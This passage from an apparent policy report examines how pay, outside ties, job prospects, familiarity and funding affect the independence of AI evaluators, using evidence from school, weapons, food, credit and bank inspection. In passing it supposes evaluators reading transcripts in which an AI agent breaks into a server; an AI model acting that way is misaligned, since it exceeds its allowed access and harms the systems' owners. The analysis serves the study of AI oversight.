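Allocation alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the raw figures. Suppose HMIs and OIs apply the same standard, and 60% of troubled schools and 25% of other schools deserve a low grade. If troubled schools make up 54% of the HMIs' inspections and 20% of the OIs', HMIs will give low grades in 44% of inspections and OIs in 32%. The 44% and 32% match the real figures, but the other percentages are invented.

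The researchers therefore compared inspections of schools with similar exam results, absence rates and previous grades, and accounted for the type of inspection. The gap in primary schools narrowed but remained statistically significant. In secondary schools, HMIs still judged 12% of schools inadequate, compared with 8% for OIs, and gave correspondingly fewer "good" grades.

These adjustments can't account for why Ofsted chose an HMI for a particular inspection, because the researchers had no record of those decisions. Ofsted might do so because parents have complained or because it fears that children are unsafe. The researchers concluded that the gap was probably real but smaller than they had estimated. Tes' *Male Ofsted inspectors 'give primaries higher grades'* pointed out that Jerrim had by then become an adviser to Ofsted.

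Even if the whole remaining gap is real, it doesn't show which group is right. HMIs may find problems that OIs miss, or they may be more willing to call a school inadequate because they don't work alongside its head teacher. OIs who run schools may also recognise when bad results have a harmless explanation. The researchers found no link between inspectors' experience and their grades, which counts a little against the idea that HMIs are harsher because years of practice have taught them what to look for.

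In 2015/16, Ofsted sent two inspectors to each of some primary schools to see whether they would agree, and analysed 24 completed visits. All the inspectors were salaried HMIs, so the exercise could not show whether freelance OIs reach the same verdicts. Pairing an HMI with an OI would have tested that directly, although two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. In written evidence to Parliament, *A response to Ofsted's work with schools inquiry*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims called the evidence on consistency "remarkably thin" and asked Ofsted to release its data on how it assigns inspectors.

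#### Schools that employ an inspector

Many of Ofsted's freelance inspectors (OIs) are school leaders, so Ofsted sometimes has to inspect a school where one of them works. According to Bokhove's *This evidence must inform the inquiry into Ofsted's reliability*, this was true of about 2% of the schools it inspected in 2022/23. *Do schools that employ an inspector get better inspection grades?* (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, 2024) compares such schools with others.

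FFT Education Datalab's *Do schools that employ an Ofsted inspector get better inspection grades* (2023) reported that schools with an inspector on the staff were less likely to get either of the two lowest grades, even after the researchers adjusted for exam results, absence and earlier grades. These schools' advantage in getting the top grade shrank greatly after the same adjustments.

Favouritism is one possible explanation, since most OIs inspect in their own region and may know the colleague who inspects their school. Inspectors also receive training that other school leaders don't, which may help them run a better school or simply prepare for a visit. Ofsted may also recruit unusually good leaders. The data cannot separate these explanations, and only some of them would make the grades inaccurate.

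### Ofsted's reassessment of its contracted inspectors

From 2009 to 2015, three companies, CfBT, Serco and Tribal, supplied Ofsted with contracted inspectors for schools and further education colleges. In a May 2014 press release, *Plans to manage school and further education inspections in-house*, the inspectorate announced that it would not continue this arrangement. It wanted direct control over selecting and training inspectors and checking their work. Its head, Sir Michael Wilshaw, had said that inspection was too important for Ofsted merely to oversee other firms' arrangements.

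Ofsted had about 3,000 contracted inspectors, and 2,800 of them expressed interest in staying. It kept 1,600 after an assessment, according to BBC News' *Ofsted purges 1,200 'not good enough' inspectors*. The official in charge said poor report writing was one of the main reasons for rejection. Russell Hobby, who led a head teachers' union, concluded that 40% of the inspectors who had been judging schools were not up to the job.

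Wilshaw rejected that conclusion when MPs questioned him in September 2015. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), he said that Ofsted needed fewer inspectors and wanted HMIs to lead more inspections, with more serving school leaders on its teams. He conceded that some of the rejected inspectors may not have been good enough. He said the selection process consisted of an online assessment followed by interviews.

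These accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but the selection tested what inspectors could do in an assessment, so the 1,200 rejections certainly do not show how often their verdicts were wrong. Ofsted would have had to re-inspect a sample of the schools those inspectors had graded to find that out.

Ofsted (2015) explained that the inspectors it kept after the reform were still contractors rather than salaried staff, but now contracted with Ofsted instead of a private firm. They had to commit to a minimum number of inspection days, and each had an HMI as a mentor. Ofsted also barred them from inspecting schools with which they had links and from running mock inspections for schools.

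Ofsted recruited more people with other jobs in education, and seven in ten of its OIs now came from good or outstanding schools and colleges. It argued that serving practitioners kept its knowledge of teaching up to date and gave inspection more credibility. To raise quality, Ofsted thus tightened its control over part-timers but kept using them. The changes may have worked, but Ofsted changed the inspections at the same time, so later grades can't show the effect of the new contracts.

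### Borrowed and directly employed weapons inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from national governments, which continued to pay them. This gave the UN quick access to specialists, many of whom already worked for governments.

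However, an inspector on loan reports to the UN while depending on his government for his salary and next post, and that government may want to know what he has seen. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq. UNSCOM had already withdrawn shortly before the American and British bombing of December 1998, and Iraq refused to let it return.

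In December 1999, the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and required its staff to be international civil servants. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, such staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments may not try to influence them. Under UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN was to pay them. UNMOVIC could use experts provided free by governments, but only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval.

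Under the plan, most of UNMOVIC's staff would be UN employees, but not every expert had to be permanent. UNMOVIC would keep lists of specialists it could call on for particular inspections. These specialists would first complete its training, then work under UN contracts while they served.

Governments lost much of their control over who carried out inspections. In 2002, Foreign Office minister Mike O'Brien told an MP that he knew of seven British nationals working full-time for UNMOVIC, but that UNMOVIC didn't have to tell the government whom it hired or what their qualifications were (Hansard, 2002). A share of Iraq's oil-export revenue financed UNMOVIC, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, but this didn't give Iraq control because the UN spent the money.

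About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking their knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes with them. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete with outside candidates for jobs at UNMOVIC. The United Nations plan attributed the loss of momentum and knowledge to the long break in inspections, so the change of employer was probably not the main cause. But the change did nothing to keep experienced people, and UNMOVIC had to train their replacements.

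The two bodies' findings in Iraq are a poor basis for comparing their staffing systems, because UNMOVIC also had a new chairman and worked in a different political situation. UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors but was not fully independent of governments, because those on the Security Council set its powers. According to the Washington Institute, the United States softened the resolution that created UNMOVIC to meet French and Russian concerns.

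### How a full day's work changes an inspector's findings

A full-time assessor has more time to learn, but also more opportunity to get tired and to compare each case with the last. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied these effects in inspections of places that serve or sell food, first in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017) and then in the final version of that paper, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*.

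Ibanez and Toffel analysed inspections to see whether the number of violations depended on the inspector's schedule. Their *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second.

Inspectors recorded more violations at a place if the one they had visited just before had poor or worsening compliance. The previous visit doesn't change conditions at the next place, so the difference probably lies in how closely inspectors look or how readily they record a violation. Bad results at the previous place had a stronger effect than good ones. Inspectors also recorded fewer violations as they spent more hours inspecting, and when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

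*Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports an estimate that fixing these schedules could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital admissions in the United States. These figures are much less certain than the scheduling effects themselves, because they assume that the same pattern holds across the country and that extra citations lead to safer food.

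The direction of the error is also clearer for tiredness than for the previous visit. An inspector who records fewer violations at the end of the day has probably missed some, but one who records more after visiting a filthy kitchen may be more alert or may be treating trivial faults as violations.

Ibanez and Toffel's study shows that an assessor can know the work well, have no stake in the result and still judge similar cases differently at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. It did not compare full-time with part-time inspectors, so it can't show that either group is better overall. A part-timer doing her only inspection of the week may also be tired if she comes to it after a day in another job.

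### What carries over to AI evaluation

The referee experiments are most relevant to outside experts who read a published risk report. Like referees, they receive a finished document and can give an opinion after a few hours' work. A modest fee would probably get more reviews finished, and a shorter deadline might speed them up at no extra cost. There is little sign that either would make the reviews worse.

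Pay could still affect the quality of an 11-week inquiry like METR's at Anthropic. A referee doesn't need weeks to learn a company's internal systems before she can begin. The journals also had no obvious stake in whether a referee recommended a paper, whereas an AI company that pays for an evaluation would usually prefer a good result.

The grading gap between HMIs and OIs is weak evidence that full-time AI evaluators would be tougher. Many OIs run schools like the ones they inspect, so their nearest equivalent in AI would be a part-time evaluator with a job at another AI company, rather than an academic virologist who tests models for a few days a year.

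The allocation problem carries over to AI much better. METR's staff investigated the attack on Hugging Face after it happened, while OpenAI's biology experts scored models before release. METR's findings would probably be more alarming even if both groups applied the same standard. The bias in AI could also be in the opposite direction, because companies choose most of their evaluators themselves. Ofsted tended to send its harsher inspectors to troubled schools, but an AI company that suspected a problem might prefer a lenient reviewer.

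An AI evaluator could adapt UNMOVIC's lists of specialists by training part-time experts in advance and putting them on its own contracts when it needed them, rather than borrowing them from organisations that have a stake in the result. METR did something similar when it contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for the Hugging Face inquiry. But UNMOVIC also had a right under Security Council resolutions to immediate and unrestricted access, and Iraq still kept inspectors out for years. An AI evaluator that copied only the staffing rules would have to negotiate access with each company.

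Evaluators are most likely to repeat the food inspectors' lapses when they judge many similar items in a row, such as transcripts of an agent's behaviour or a model's answers to dangerous questions. A reader who has just seen an agent break into a server may find the next transcript more sinister than she otherwise would, and she may skim the last one of the day. Evaluators could easily check for this by giving two people the same transcripts in opposite orders and comparing their scores.

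## Does it matter if evaluators have other clients, shares or future jobs in the industry?

Freelance school inspectors gave low grades less often than Ofsted's salaried staff, and many of them also worked in schools. AI evaluators can have similar ties to the industry they judge. They may own shares from an earlier job at an AI company, advise a company, or hope to work for one. Exclusivity rules could forbid some of these ties, but AI companies discussed exclusivity for a different purpose in autumn 2026.

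### Two kinds of exclusivity

Banning evaluators from having outside interests, such as shares or other jobs, protects their assessments, because people with nothing to gain from a favourable verdict have less reason to give one.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared embedded evaluators could take confidential information to competitors. The companies and evaluators were therefore discussing a ban on evaluators working at one AI company while stationed at another. They were also considering having company employees watch the evaluators at work.

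The companies have some reason to worry. Embedded evaluators may see unreleased models and learn how the company improved them. Hackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

Banning evaluators from working for a company's rivals could make assessments worse. Suppose a company tells its evaluators that recording every message between its internal agents is impractical. An evaluator who has seen another company do it knows the claim is wrong. She may not be allowed to say where she saw it, but she can ask better questions than a colleague who has only worked at one company.

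How much a ban on other clients would restrict evaluators depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, a test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October and another review of Anthropic on 5 November. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could still do all this work by sending different people to each company, but it would soon run short of staff. Its website listed 27 technical staff in late November, and stationing six at each of the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* would use 24 of them. If the ban applied to organisations, METR could not have assessed those four companies in the same month.

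Exclusivity of this kind also makes an evaluator more dependent on its client. A firm that earns equal fees from four AI companies loses a quarter of that income if one drops it, while a firm with a single client loses all its fees. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but if its only host ended its access, it would have no other company's internal material to work on.

Evaluators can protect secrets without giving up other clients. In February 2026, METR described how it does this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model a codename, and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

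These barriers also prevent colleagues working on different companies from freely comparing what they have learned. METR's rules allow some comparisons, such as saying that one company's model scored higher than another's on tests of autonomous work. A company that gives METR access still has to trust it to follow its own rules, but this arrangement keeps more of the benefit of working with several companies than a ban would.

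### Shares and consulting work

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a researcher who leaves for an evaluator may still own a lot of them. If she owns $2 million of shares and expects a damning report to lower their price by 5%, she would expect to lose $100,000 by publishing it. Most reports probably wouldn't move the price that much, but a finding that delayed a product or a stock market listing could.

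Shares can also make an evaluator too harsh on a company's competitors. An evaluator who owns shares in Anthropic might profit from a critical report on OpenAI if customers switched to Anthropic. A rule that only barred her from assessing Anthropic would not remove this conflict.

The evaluator Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo charges for its work but refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The published rules don't mention shares in a company's competitors, former jobs or personal relationships, but Apollo describes these rules as only part of a longer internal policy.

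METR puts more emphasis on disclosure. In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, it commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any others in the relevant assessment. This lets a small organisation keep a specialist on a project when nobody else could do the work. But readers who learn of a conflict still don't know whether it changed the verdict, or by how much.

METR has tightened at least one of its rules and no longer accepts any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts to less than half of its funding.

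Consulting may be a more persistent problem than shares. An evaluator can sell her shares, but a consultant has to keep her client pleased for as long as she wants the work. Suppose a biologist advises Google two days a month and also scores OpenAI's models. She has a reason to be lenient with Google if she ever reviews it, and perhaps a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. Barring all consultants would remove these conflicts, but it would also exclude people who keep their knowledge current through practical work. Ofsted kept using serving school leaders for this reason.

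### Competing with AI companies for staff

Evaluators recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they assess. METR said in its fundraising appeal that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models. It therefore needs researchers who might otherwise work for those companies, and has to compete for them on pay.

The nonprofit METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. In August 2026 it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 a year and still could not find enough people for its team of 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

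AI companies pay employees in shares as well as salary. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million per person in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That average is about three times METR's highest advertised salary. Giving 35 people the same amount would cost $52.5 million a year on top of their salaries, nearly three quarters of the $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August.

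Good salaries might make evaluators more independent by reducing the temptation to leave for a company they assess. Nobody appears to have tested this in AI, and AI companies pay so much more that a modest raise would probably make little difference. An evaluation organization that paid much less would depend more on people who were already rich or who cared unusually strongly about the work.

Recruiting from AI companies also exposes evaluators to criticism. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. Such links are a reason to check METR's verdicts, but not evidence that any verdict was wrong. Former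 employees may be more sympathetic to their old company, but may also know its weaknesses.

Requiring recruits to sell their shares would remove one of these links. Employees of a private company often can't sell when they want to, so the rule could force a recruit to choose between a job at an evaluator and much of her savings. Requiring a sale should be more reasonable once the company is listed on a stock market and any initial restrictions on selling have ended.

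### Do job prospects make assessors softer?

An evaluator may also be thinking about her next job. If she hopes Anthropic will hire her, she might go easy on its models, or she might try to impress the company by finding flaws its own staff missed. Studies of other professions have found evidence for both.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some of their analysts later go to work for companies they rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares those analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose two agencies give a company the same rating, and then only one raises it, shortly before its analyst joins the company. If the company's finances had improved, the other agency should have raised its rating too.

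Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, so the analysts probably weren't just lenient in general. The inflated ratings also became less informative when compared with market measures of the companies' credit quality, which suggests that the analysts became less accurate as well as less strict.

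Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked for a similar pattern among US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners decide whether to grant patents, and some later join firms that file applications. These examiners granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient toward other firms that might have hired them.

The leniency was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Friendship and a sincere belief that the firms' applications were good are therefore less likely explanations, since neither should vary with the number of vacancies. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that the extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

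A study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a different result. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the chief executive was a defendant.

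Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with tougher enforcement, although there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. DeHaan and colleagues suggest that lawyers use difficult cases to develop their skills and show them to future employers. The study can't fully separate this effect from ability, because the best lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers.

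Differences between the employers may explain much of the difference between these studies' results. A company benefits directly when an analyst inflates its credit rating. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who can build a strong case, and it has less reason to resent her for having won one.

AI companies resemble both kinds of employer. They benefit from a lenient assessment, as the rated companies did, but they also hire people to find faults in their own models. A published review that itemises its objections, like METR's in May 2026, lets potential employers see how skilled the evaluators are. When only the company sees the work, evaluators have less of a public reputation to protect, so they have more reason to please the company.

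Researchers could test whether the prospect of a job in the industry affects assessments by comparing how evaluators who later joined a company had judged its models with how their colleagues judged the same models. There are still too few evaluators and too many jointly written reports for that. Until then, the studies of credit analysts and patent examiners give good reason for caution about evaluators who are negotiating for a job with a company they are assessing, but weaker reason to distrust everyone who might want to work in the industry one day.

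### When evaluators get to know the company too well

Evaluators who don't want a job at the company they assess can still become lenient, because after months of eating lunch with its staff they may come to see problems as the staff do. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. That should help the team learn more, but it may also make them feel more like colleagues.

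Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 factory audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Large brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for problems such as unsafe conditions and underpaid workers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

Auditing experience and familiarity with a particular factory were associated with opposite results. This matters when designing evaluators' jobs, because a full-time evaluator can gain a lot of experience without assessing the same company for years.

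Some of the effect of repeat visits may have innocent explanations. A factory may have corrected the faults the auditor found last time, although a new auditor would then find fewer faults too. A returning auditor may also understand the factory better and stop recording things that only look like violations. The study measured what auditors reported, so it can't show how many real violations returning auditors missed.

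#### Nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They work there full-time and get to know the equipment and the staff, but the commission employs them and has long limited each posting to seven years. The limit is a precaution and does not show that inspectors become lenient after that time. Inspectors from the commission's regional offices, who do not see the plant's staff every day, also visit for specialised checks.

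Banking provides more direct evidence of capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to banks and hesitated to challenge them. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. Beim relied heavily on interviews held after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, so his report can't show how common capture was. But it suggests that capture can occur even when supervisors are public employees and can't take fees from the banks they oversee.

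Replacing supervisors can cause problems too. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 had changed much of the team supervising the bank, and the departing supervisors took a lot of knowledge with them. Some of the missed examinations should have happened before the reorganisation, so it was not the only cause.

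Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, he said, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic. A small team may have to rely more on the company's employees to tell it where to look, which would make good relations with them more valuable.

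There is little sign so far that familiarity has softened METR's public findings. As part of its 11-week inquiry at Anthropic, METR wrote that the company's public risk report understated how much its AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR published this in the month Anthropic planned to list its shares. But the inquiry was formally separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, and 11 weeks is short compared with a bank supervisor's posting.

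### How long should an evaluator stay?

Rotation limits familiarity by moving evaluators to another company after a set time. Its main drawback is that each replacement has to learn the system from the beginning. If learning takes *L* hours and an evaluator stays for *T* working hours, she spends *L*/*T* of her time learning. The table uses a working year of 1,800 hours and compares the 80 hours of learning from the earlier example with a harder case of 400 hours. Both learning times are invented.

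| Length of stay | Share spent learning, if it takes 80 hours | If it takes 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 12% | 59% |
| 1 year | 4% | 22% |
| 3 years | 1% | 7% |
| 7 years | Under 1% | 3% |

Longer postings free up evaluators' time, but most of the gain comes early. In the harder case, extending a stay from 17 weeks to a year frees 37% of the evaluator's time for findings, while extending it from three years to seven frees only 4%. The evaluator's loyalty to the company may keep growing throughout. This favours postings of perhaps one to three years, although AI companies change their systems so often that an evaluator who stays also has to keep learning.

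An evaluator can reduce the loss further by replacing its team gradually. If it replaces two of six people every six months, each person stays for 18 months, and four people already know the system at each change. Newcomers can learn from those four but may also pick up their assumptions, so it would help to have newcomers write down what surprises them before anyone explains it.

Rotating evaluators between companies is harder for METR, which has 27 technical staff, than for a national bank regulator. METR may have only one or two people who can judge a particular kind of safety argument, and moving them could leave nobody to replace them. The new company would also have to let them in. Reuters described a ban on working at two companies at once, which would still allow consecutive postings. However, an evaluator who goes straight from Anthropic to OpenAI brings recent trade secrets as well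 as useful comparisons, so the companies might ask for a gap between postings.

A cooling-off period restricts the jobs evaluators can take later. Under a US law of 2004, a senior examiner responsible for a particular bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make it harder for a company to reward a favourable report with an immediate job, but the company could still promise a job once the year had passed. The patent examiners' leniency toward several possible employers suggests that a rule covering only one company would address only part of the problem.

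A wider rule would be expensive for evaluators' staff. A researcher who had to wait a year before joining OpenAI would give up $1.5 million in shares, based on the 2025 average. Knowing this, some people would never take a job at an evaluator. METR could pay departing staff while they waited, which would cost up to $503,000 each at its highest advertised salary.

The same trade-off applies to people moving from AI companies to evaluators. A two-year ban on all evaluation work would keep out researchers whose inside knowledge was still current. A narrower rule could bar a former Anthropic researcher from judging Anthropic for two years but let her assess Google or OpenAI, if she had sold her Anthropic shares. She could also explain to colleagues how such companies usually train their models, as long as she kept Anthropic's secrets and took no part in judging its work.

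## Who pays AI evaluators today, and what ties come with the money?

An evaluator's staff can sell their shares and turn down consulting work, but their employer still needs money to pay them. That money may come from AI companies, donors, investors or governments. Any of these funders may prefer some findings to others, and most can stop paying.

### How much of the funding is visible?

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The AI companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

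The same outside evaluators appeared in several companies' cards, and some had received money from companies they helped to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and public bodies supplied much of the funding, which was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

Some funders can look important purely by chance. If each of 40 grants came from one of 20 funders picked at random, the average funder would make two grants, but two or three would probably make none and the busiest would make about five. Real funding has to be more concentrated than that before the pattern means anything. This test is easy to pass, because foundations differ greatly in wealth and few take an interest in AI, and most specialised fields would probably pass it. Funding that concentrated suggests that evaluators would struggle to replace certain funders, but it doesn't show that those funders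 influence findings.

The map also includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI backed the project and could see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not reveal that access until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). A map made a week earlier would probably have omitted Epoch's connection to OpenAI.

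Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch held back. A company that owns a test could train its model on the answers. The 50 hidden questions offer some protection, because a model that has memorised the other 250 should do noticeably worse on them.

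Some contracts make this sort of secrecy the default. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and one of them counts the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An assessor who signed it would probably need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. Foundations, by contrast, often list their grants online. The map is therefore more likely to miss payments from companies than donations. If companies had paid for 40 of the 166 outside evaluations and only half of those payments were public, the map would put their share at 12% instead of 24%. (The 40 is invented.)

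### Fees from the companies under review

OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free model use. It said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". It listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes as testers of its o3 model, but didn't say which, if any, were among the paid consultants.

An evaluator that relies on a company's fees may have to lay people off if the company stops paying. An evaluator that accepts free model use instead of fees may need the company's help to run its tests, but it can still pay its staff if the company withdraws that help.

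OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 leave the same gap. The four assessors are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes in some detail what each will examine, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises how much control OpenAI keeps over the work. Neither mentions fees. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

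METR's own policy bars it from taking a fee from OpenAI. Apollo normally charges for its work and is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, so OpenAI is probably paying it. If each of the six earned a hypothetical $200,000 a year, their salaries for that period would total $400,000, which either OpenAI or Apollo's other funders would have to pay. There is less evidence about whether OpenAI is paying Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

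Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

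A possible takeover could influence an evaluator more than any fee. Goodfire's owners turned down a $5 billion offer, which is fairly strong evidence that they value working independently, at least for now. But they would become rich if they changed their minds, which would give them reason to stay on good terms with the would-be buyer. Small evaluators with rare skills will probably attract other offers, and an evaluator that accepts one becomes part of the buyer's internal safety team.

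Laws that require outside audits may also make company fees more common. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party" to check that they comply with it. A company that hires an auditor would normally also pay it. The law would guarantee auditors an income, but each company could still replace an auditor it disliked with a friendlier one.

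### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluating AI models, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That is nearly three times METR's recent $71 million in commitments. But the $1 billion is not a contract price, and the companies haven't said how much of Anthropic's share Accenture will receive in fees.

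Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies and is itself the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as Stanciuc reported. It could probably afford to lose the evaluation fees. A damning report would cause it more trouble with its clients, because Accenture would be recommending Claude to them while publishing reasons to avoid it.

These ties also give Accenture some reason to be careful. Its own staff rely on the tools, and clients would blame it for recommending a model that later caused them serious harm. But Accenture could protect those interests by finding the faults and reporting them privately to Anthropic, so these ties give it much less reason to publish.

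More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and there is no sign that the fee depends on results, but it is hard to see how Accenture could meet the condition about other business.

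Anthropic defends funding the work by saying that it is urgent and nobody else is ready to pay for it. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed pooled or government funding in a policy framework in June. The agreement lets Accenture evaluate other developers' models and lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators, which should make it easier for either side to leave. It is less certain that Anthropic's fees will be temporary, since Anthropic will have helped Accenture build a large evaluation business that needs paying clients.

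### Evaluators that live on donations

METR and AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, both refuse money from frontier AI companies, and AVERI also refuses cash from the companies' executives. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit of it, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

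METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised $71 million, more than five times as much, in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. The $71 million would still cover four years of salaries for METR's 35 staff if they all earned the highest salary it advertises, so METR can risk upsetting a donor.

METR also has many donors. It names the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and smaller foundations and individuals. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR lists these donors without amounts, so readers can't tell whether it could manage without the largest. An evaluator that got half its income from one donor would have to shrink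 if that donor left, even if it had many others.

A long list of donors also offers less protection if they take advice from the same people. Many donors interested in AI safety rely on the same few experts to recommend grants. Ten donors who all listen to one adviser may stop funding an evaluator at the same time if that adviser loses confidence in it.

#### Short grants and uneven income

Apollo Research was in demand in 2024 but did not have a secure income. It was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had hired five people in six months. In its *18 Month Update* that year, Apollo said it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and that its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

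Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was an early supporter of Apollo Research. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant to help the evaluator get started. In a later call for projects to improve AI evaluations, Open Philanthropy said it expected to give grants of between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. Even a $5 million grant, spread over two years, would not quite pay for five researchers at METR's top advertised salary.

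A six-month grant can put more pressure on an evaluator than a larger two-year grant, because the evaluator's staff have to start asking for the next one almost immediately. They may then choose projects that will produce impressive results before the deadline. That would make their work shallower, but not more favorable to AI companies.

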